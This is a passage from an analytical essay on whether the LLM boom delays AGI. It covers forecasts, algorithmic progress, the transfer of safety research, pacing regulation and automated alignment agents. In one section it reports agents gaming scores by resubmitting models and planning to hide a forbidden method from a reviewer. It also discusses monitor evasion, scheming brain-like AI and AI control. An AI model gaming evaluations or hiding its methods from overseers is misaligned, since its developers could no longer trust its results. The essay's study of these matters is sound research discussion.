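Giving up on LLMs at the first sign of trouble can also delay AGI, because the trouble may be a false alarm. If a field with the 95/5 split abandoned a working LLM route after one year, AGI would arrive in year 5 instead of year 2.1.

OpenAI's own records of pretraining loss show how such an alarm could have happened. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Somebody watching only this number in late 2025, when Sutskever was complaining about scaling, might reasonably have concluded that pretraining had stopped improving models.

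Then loss started to fall quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The apparent stall lasted nearly three years without the route having failed, so sensible researchers might take longer than that to recognise a real failure.

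### What a delay of five to ten years would require

Chollet said in 2024 that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years, partly through secrecy and partly by drawing resources to LLMs. In the basic example, diverting 15% of the field delays AGI by nine months, and only if LLMs fail. Even if everyone had worked on the alternative from the start, the field would have finished in year 4 instead of year 8.75, a difference of less than five years.

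The example can produce a longer delay if its assumptions change enough:

- With a fixed total and instant switching, the field would have to take 22 years to recognise that LLMs had failed for the 95/5 split to cost five years more than the 80/20 split, and 27 for it to cost ten more.
- If the boom doubled the field and then collapsed, the field would have to shrink by about 70% from its peak to arrive five years later than it would have without a boom, and by nearly 80% to arrive ten years later.
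- If the alternative needs a fixed number of years however many people work on it, and the boom stopped that work completely, every year of the boom would cost a year.

The last of these is probably closest to what some critics fear, since a few ideas may need slow work that adding more researchers can't speed up. But the number of papers on the alternatives grew, and start-ups devoted to them have raised billions.

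Secrecy could delay AGI more than diversion could. If secrecy halved everybody's output, AGI would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1 if the LLM route works, and 12.75 instead of 8.75 if it fails. Nobody has measured how much secrecy slows AI research, and halving is probably an overestimate. Still, of Chollet's two reasons, secrecy is more likely to explain a delay of several years.

If AGI arrives at the end of 2028, Chollet's estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay implies that it would otherwise have arrived between the end of 2018 and the end of 2023, which isn't credible. The estimate can be right only if AGI is still a long way off, or if the systems that other people call AGI in 2028 don't meet Chollet's definition.

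### Forecasts that point to 2027 and 2028

Several well-informed people now expect AGI about that soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that it was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects something close to AGI even sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

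Their main evidence is a METR estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR put the pace at 1.9 times the historical trend, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. That means AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues then extended this and other recent trends by several methods:

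| Method | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, fitted to the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's "research taste" (judgement about what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they rest on mostly the same evidence. The group's opinions have also changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Even the most aggressive version of its model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times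 or more by November. A model whose forecast was so far off after three months could be far off again, in either direction.

METR would not be surprised if the true pace were anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and critics have offered less dramatic explanations for the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, so the steep fall in loss would reflect delayed progress.

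A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by another pseudonymous writer, makes a similar case about Anthropic. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started using reinforcement learning heavily to train them to reason. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found, on three of its four measures, that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived.

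If these critics are right, progress may continue at its recent pace, but there is less reason to expect it to keep speeding up. The forecasts would then move later, though LLMs could still lead to AGI.

### Do the forecasts assume that LLMs are enough?

Every method in the table extends a trend in LLMs or in the work of people who use them. None of the trends includes a point where the LLM route runs into something it can't do, the outcome LeCun and Sutton expect. Someone who gives that outcome a 40% chance should move 40% of their probability from these dates to later ones.

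The same goes for OpenAI's outlook. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the key to understanding AI's advances is how fast companies get better at training predictors on very large datasets. He thinks 2027 could conceivably bring a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, and expects new "transformative" abilities when loss falls to about 0.68–0.70. OpenAI's latest unreleased model has reached 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Getting from there to 0.70 would take two or three months at the recent rate of improvement, or about a year and a half at the rate before 2026.

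But nobody knows whether those abilities will include the ones critics say are missing, such as learning on the job. Loss is also an incomplete guide to what models can do. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

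Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how general this is, using 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So roughly half of the progress came from something other than better text prediction. The forecasts therefore depend on LLMs plus reinforcement learning being enough, which is a weaker and more plausible assumption than the scaling assumption that AAAI's respondents rejected.

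The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher requires even less, because LLMs would only have to become excellent at AI research. They could then build AGI using a different approach.

### Better algorithms or bigger computers

While chips were too slow, more money and researchers could do little to bring about the neural network AlexNet sooner. If ideas are now the bottleneck, diverting researchers from other routes to AGI should cause a longer delay than it did then.

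Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that ideas matter a great deal. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss figures. According to 机器之心, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had become the main source of growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best available. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding that figure.

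This is mildly encouraging for small laboratories with a different idea, but they still depend on big computers. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating data.

The kind of algorithmic improvement also matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using every combination of methods and public text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 44, which means efficiency nearly doubled every year.

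Better-filtered web text is useless to a system that learns Go by playing itself, and of little use to a world model trained on video. Better training methods could help either. The gains from better data and better training methods multiply, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms, and on that scale training methods account for about a third of the total. If a third of LLM work carried over to the alternative in the two-route example, concentration would be the better choice whenever p exceeded 56%, down from 66%. This measure of spillovers is crude. Patel and Han tested only small models, and they think better designs mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible.

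Because of that last point, researchers could overlook a good alternative. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical design that is only 1.1 times as efficient as its rival in a small training run but 4 times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. A start-up that could afford only the small run would see almost no advantage and might abandon the design.

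Davidson's own subject is whether AI that does AI research will keep speeding itself up. The answer depends on

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

In simple models where AI does the research and the supply of chips is fixed, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Methods that pay off only at large scale inflate estimates of r, because training runs kept growing after people invented those methods. Davidson thinks the error is small if companies measure their progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data. If r is above 1 for LLM research, the assumption of a fixed 10 units a year in the two-route example is badly wrong, and the LLM route, if it works, would reach AGI sooner under either split.

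### If LLMs find their own successor

Even if LLMs don't become AGI, they might discover how to build it. Suppose that after its 20 units the LLM route has produced no AGI, only research agents that triple the field's output on both routes.

| What the agents do | 95/5 split | 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| All work on the alternative at once | 3.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Keep to the old split until year 5, then all switch | 6.2 years | 5.7 years |

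If the agents turn to the alternative at once, the 95/5 split gives the earlier date even though LLMs have failed, because it produced the agents sooner. Any speed-up is enough for this to hold. But the choice of split changes the date by three to six months, while pointing the agents at the alternative promptly saves two years or more. The date therefore depends most on how soon companies redirect their agents, a decision they will make after they have good ones.

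Agents already do some of this work for LLMs. 虎嗅网 reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finish without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and that Codex contributed to insights about pretraining. Improving a familiar method is easier than inventing its replacement, and in Epoch's tests agents fell well short of a new method that people had devised. If agents triple only LLM research, the alternative doesn't speed up, and with the 95/5 split AGI still takes 8.75 years if the LLM route fails.

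In a mixed outcome, LeCun and Chollet would have been right that AGI needed a different design, but the boom would still have been a quick way to get it, as their opponents said. Today's neglect would also cause less delay. By year 5 of the original example, the 95/5 split has left undone 7.5 units of work that the 80/20 split would have finished. People would need nine months to catch up on their own, or three with agents that triple the field's output. The agents would save less time on work with robots or long training runs, where much of the time is spent waiting for experiments to finish.

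## What the balance of effort implies for safety research

Three leading AI conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to mid-2026. An LLM read every title and abstract and classified 2,328 of the papers as AI safety, meaning work on the dangers of the most capable systems or on misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS. Their share of all papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%, with especially fast growth between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT appeared.

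These figures are strong evidence that LLMs have not starved safety research. The LLM boom probably created most of this research. In 2019, five of the nine papers had ties to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the growth came from researchers without such ties.

Safety research seems unusually concentrated on LLMs. Nobody has counted the safety papers that concern only LLMs, but the topics of safety papers allow a rough estimate. About 1,050 are on training models to behave as intended, attacking them to find weaknesses, safeguards, monitoring, and tests for dangerous abilities. If all of these are about LLMs, along with half of the 955 papers on interpretability and resistance to hostile inputs and none of the other 323, LLMs account for about two thirds of safety papers. Their share of all papers at leading AI conferences is roughly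 a fifth to a quarter.

If AGI turns out not to be an LLM, the value of this work will depend on how much of it carries over.

### What would carry over to another kind of system

Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it, or have another AI read it, to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. This works only on systems that reason in words, so it would be useless on a JEPA world model, which plans with abstract summaries. Program synthesis might offer something better, because people can read the program itself if it is short enough.

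Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing by studying its neurons and the connections between them. The tools they use on LLMs should also work on other neural networks, since they developed several of them on networks that recognise images. But most of their findings about LLMs wouldn't carry over. For example, a map of the concepts inside an LLM would be little help in locating concepts in a network that learned from video.

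Researchers used human feedback to train other systems before they used it to train language models. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people compare about 900 pairs of short clips. The method could therefore work on many systems that learn from rewards. But an LLM has already learned a lot from text about what people mean, and a system that had learned only from its own experience might find ways to get good ratings without doing what the raters meant.

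Capability tests measure what a system can do, such as break into a computer network. A practical test should work on any design that can attempt the task, but a written exam only works on systems that can read. Testers also need to know how to get the best performance out of a system, which is harder to work out when the design is new.

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will never do certain things. Such proofs suit small programs and explicit rules much better than large neural networks, so a logic engine like the ones Goertzel favours might be easier to make safe this way than an LLM.

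AI control and agent foundations depend less on what is inside the system. AI control restricts what an AI can do and watches its actions in case it is hostile, while agent foundations is the theory of how any goal-directed system would behave. Together they account for only 36 of the 2,328 papers (1.5%), although a lot of safety research appears on blogs and in preprints that this count leaves out.

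Suppose that 95 of 100 safety researchers work on LLMs and five on an alternative, and that the alternative becomes AGI. If none of the LLM work carries over, only five people's work is useful, compared with 20 with an 80-20 split. If half of it carries over, the equivalent of 52.5 people's work is useful with the first split and 60 with the second. Making safety methods less dependent on a system's design could therefore help more than moving people between designs.

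The family tree in the Astral Codex Ten essay suggests that how much safety research on LLMs might carry over to AGI depends on how recently the two share an ancestor. Nearly all of it should carry over if AGI branches off after the 2024 models that learned to reason at length in text, but little beyond general interpretability tools and control would if the last common ancestor is a simple neural network of the 1960s.

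### How one dominant design can help

Concentrating effort on LLMs has advantages for safety. Researchers can study the systems that companies are building, see how they fail in use, and check whether a fix works. In 2015, people who worried about AGI had to guess what it would look like. A flaw in one company's LLM is also likely to turn up in another's, so one published fix may help the whole industry.

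LLM agents often leave written evidence of what they intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an AI monitor that read 1,601 records of agents doing safety research, including the agents' reasoning. The monitor caught cheating in 39. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One wrote, "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others described how they would disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. An agent that planned without words could do the same and leave nothing for a monitor to read. But nobody knows how much cheating the monitor missed, and the agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

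Few organisations can train a leading LLM, which also makes oversight easier because governments and inspectors have fewer places to watch. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators embedded in the company, who are meant to have roughly the same access as employees. Inspectors would struggle to do this at hundreds of small laboratories, each working on a different AI design.

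These advantages may shrink even if LLMs stay dominant, because companies are changing how they train them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with rewards, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. A model that learns to collect rewards has different faults from one that learns mainly by imitating text, so as LLMs learn more from rewards, their safety problems may come to resemble those of the rival approaches.

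### Byrnes's cheap successor

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks most safety researchers are preparing for the wrong kind of AI. According to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he expects LLMs to plateau before they become truly dangerous and thinks the real threat is "brain-like AGI" based on actor-critic reinforcement learning. One part of such a system (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) predicts how much reward will follow. Both parts adjust when the result is better or worse than predicted.

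In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues from the human cortex, which he regards as one general learning algorithm repeated across the brain. This algorithm lets people learn farming and rocket design, though evolution prepared them for neither. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, so he infers that the algorithm is simple enough for somebody to find. He expects the discovery to come from researchers who experiment with small models. He thinks that once such a system does anything impressive, it will need very little further research to become superintelligent. He guesses that a single consumer graphics chip could train and run one at human level. He therefore expects an AI that "emerges suddenly into an utterly unprepared world".

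His second essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), argues that this AI would be egregiously misaligned and would scheme against people unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough first. He gives only a little weight to how nice Claude seems. In his view, LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text, while a brain-like system would get its power from learning to obtain rewards.

Critics can accept that LLMs won't reach AGI and still doubt that the change to AGI would be sudden. In the comments on *Foom and doom 1*, one critic points out that older arguments for gradual progress apply to any design, and finds Byrnes's replies to them unconvincing. Very profitable technologies rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough that somebody could have made years earlier, because people usually find and sell a weaker version first. The cortex may also work roughly as a transformer does, by building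 a model that predicts the world. AGI might then be an LLM with some extra parts, and much of today's safety work would carry over.

Others ask why the discovery should come soon, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century without finding its algorithm. A partial answer is that the experiments have become cheap. By a rough estimate from 2025, a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and a training run of that size cost about $200,000. That would explain why nobody succeeded in 1995, but it doesn't show that anybody will succeed soon.

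Byrnes's argument that the discovery will be sudden rests heavily on guesses about the brain that no experiment has confirmed. But the neglect can matter even if he is wrong about some of this. A successor that took three years to mature would still give safety researchers little time if almost none of them had studied it before.

If Byrnes is right, though, the research that critics want on other routes to AGI would be dangerous. By keeping researchers away from brain-like designs, the LLM boom would give the world more time to learn how to control them. Astera, where Byrnes works, is also funding an attempt to build brain-inspired AGI. On his view, more money for such attempts makes sense only if safety research gets far enough ahead of them. A few dozen more people could make a noticeable difference to that safety research, since so few work on it now.

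### Designs meant to be safe from the start

Some alternatives exist because their inventors consider them safer than LLM agents. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer.

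Such a system could act as a guard for an agent of any design. Before the agent acted, the guard would estimate

chance of harm = sum over theories of (chance the theory is true × chance of harm if it is)

and block the action if the result was too high. Suppose that the favourite theory has a 90% chance of being true and puts the risk at 0.1%, while another has a 10% chance and puts the risk at 20%. The overall chance of harm is about 2.1%. A guard with a limit of 1% would block the action, even though the favourite theory alone would have let it through.

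In 2024, David Dalrymple, Bengio and others made a related proposal called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions will avoid those outcomes or keep their probability below a limit. The guarantee is only as reliable as the first two parts. A proof that a laboratory robot will never make a dangerous virus is worthless if the model's biology is wrong, or if nobody listed the virus as dangerous.

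Both papers were research plans, and neither presented a working system that could compete with an LLM. The best evidence that such proofs are feasible comes from ordinary software. In 2009, computer scientists proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification. seL4 had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. Nobody has done anything comparable for an AI that acts freely in the world.

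LLMs may make such proofs practical. They can already write proofs that a computer checks, so they might take over much of the work that people did by hand for seL4. It is less clear that they can supply a correct model of biology. Bengio worries about the LLM industry's products, but he also planned to use existing open models as a starting point for Scientist AI, so his project would benefit from the industry's work.

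The dominance of LLMs has probably not deprived these projects of money. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors; LeCun's company raised about 34 times as much in one round. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme on guaranteed safety. Both began after the arrival of ChatGPT, which Bengio has said made him turn to safety. Without LLMs, donors and officials would probably have felt less urgency. The projects are more likely to suffer from the high price of researchers and chips.

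### Rules based on the size of a training run

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most powerful AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵, though the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Neither rule is limited to language models, so both would cover a general-purpose world model trained with enough computation.

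A successor to LLMs that took little compute to train wouldn't reach the regulatory thresholds. A training run of 3 × 10²³ operations is about 1/330 of California's threshold and 1/33 of Europe's. California's threshold is becoming a poor fit for LLMs too. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train than the threshold.

These rules give companies only a tiny incentive to find approaches that need less computing power. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $67 million at the 2025 price. The cost of training is already a much stronger reason to use less computing power than avoiding the paperwork is.

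### Proposals to slow the frontier

In 2026 several companies and researchers proposed something stronger, which they call pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed, a definition that covers any design. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. The details of a particular scheme would determine whether it covers alternatives to LLMs.

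Amodei's essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. He opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly stronger new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day version and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

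OpenAI's Pachocki suggested that companies agree not to push pretraining loss below a set level until they can understand and monitor their models better. Larsen and Dean, researchers at the AI Futures Project, would instead cap the share of computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable.

| Proposal | Forecast effect | Would it cover a system that isn't an LLM? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on pretraining loss | slower progress until companies pass the limit | no, unless it predicts text |
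| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | delays rapid AI self-improvement by about a year | yes, but it would barely affect cheap experiments |
| 60–90 day waiting period | delays full automation of AI research by about two months | yes, if it counts as a frontier model |
| 14-day waiting period | delays full automation of AI research by about two weeks | the same |
| One six-week delay to initial training | delays dangerous abilities by two or three days | no |

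The figure for the cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), and the figures for the waiting periods and the training delay come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). These figures are medians or rough estimates from models of LLM progress, so they don't allow for a breakthrough outside LLMs.

The limit on loss would do the most to redirect research. Anthropic's Kaplan objects that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. The limit could also stop a less capable model before a more capable one. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 149 for o3, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

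In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider what would happen if a company began to train its models on something other than predicting the next token. Training them to fill in missing words would be enough to make perplexity scores hard to compare. They still favour the limit because it would provide more time and companies could amend it. But they worry that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and that anyone who stole those methods, or a company that broke the agreement, could then advance very quickly. Unused work on other designs could build up in the same way.

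The cap on computing power would affect the choice of approach differently. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, so capping that share at 15% would leave its researchers with less than a quarter of their current computing power. Some would presumably turn to ideas they could test with less of it, and work might shift from giant training runs to program synthesis. World models that need a lot of video would be set back along with LLMs.

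The rules for such a cap could miss the most dangerous result of that shift. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, treat activities that need little computing power as negligible. This is sensible if progress comes from big experiments, but it leaves a serious gap if Byrnes is right, because the experiments he fears most are small. A stricter rule would have to cover small experiments in universities and people's homes, and would be very hard to enforce.

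Rules that depend on what a system can do avoid this problem only if somebody tests the system in time. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares waiting for proof of danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. For a familiar LLM, testers can at least use earlier models to estimate where the danger begins, but a new design would have no earlier models to go by.

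Liability for harm covers every design equally, since a court doesn't need to ask how a system works or how much it cost to train. Amodei wants new rules to leave existing liability intact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. Liability also comes too late when a disaster causes more damage than any company could pay for.

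### Agents that do alignment research

If a new design appears while safety researchers are focused on another, AI agents might help them catch up. Chen and colleagues tested how well agents can already do safety research on LLMs. They chose ten failures with existing benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

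The agents reduced all ten failures, and the improvements held on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for reducing seven of the failures from 28 safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods per failure and keep the best, while the researchers submitted their ideas once and couldn't improve them. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

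In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65% on a safety audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full safety training.

Every model in these experiments was an LLM, and most of the methods depended on that. About three quarters of them trained a model on text it had written itself, such as answers that didn't flatter the user. That can't work on a system that doesn't produce text. The general procedure of proposing a change, training a small model and scoring it could work on any design that takes little compute to train and has good benchmarks, but a new design might meet neither condition.

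It would also have little literature for the agents to read, which could be a bigger handicap than it sounds. For each failure, the agents mostly converged on already prominent methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were versions of one approach. In a test on sycophancy, agents that skipped the literature review closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4% for agents that did the review, though each figure comes from a single run. Forcing the agents to be original gave mixed results. In a separate safety audit, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

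Agents could also produce safety research with errors that nobody notices. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could happen even if the agents are honest, because important parts of alignment research have no clear test of success and people can't reliably judge the results. Developers might then be confident that a system was safe when it wasn't. The risk would be greatest with an unfamiliar design, because human reviewers would have the least experience to draw on when checking the agents' work.
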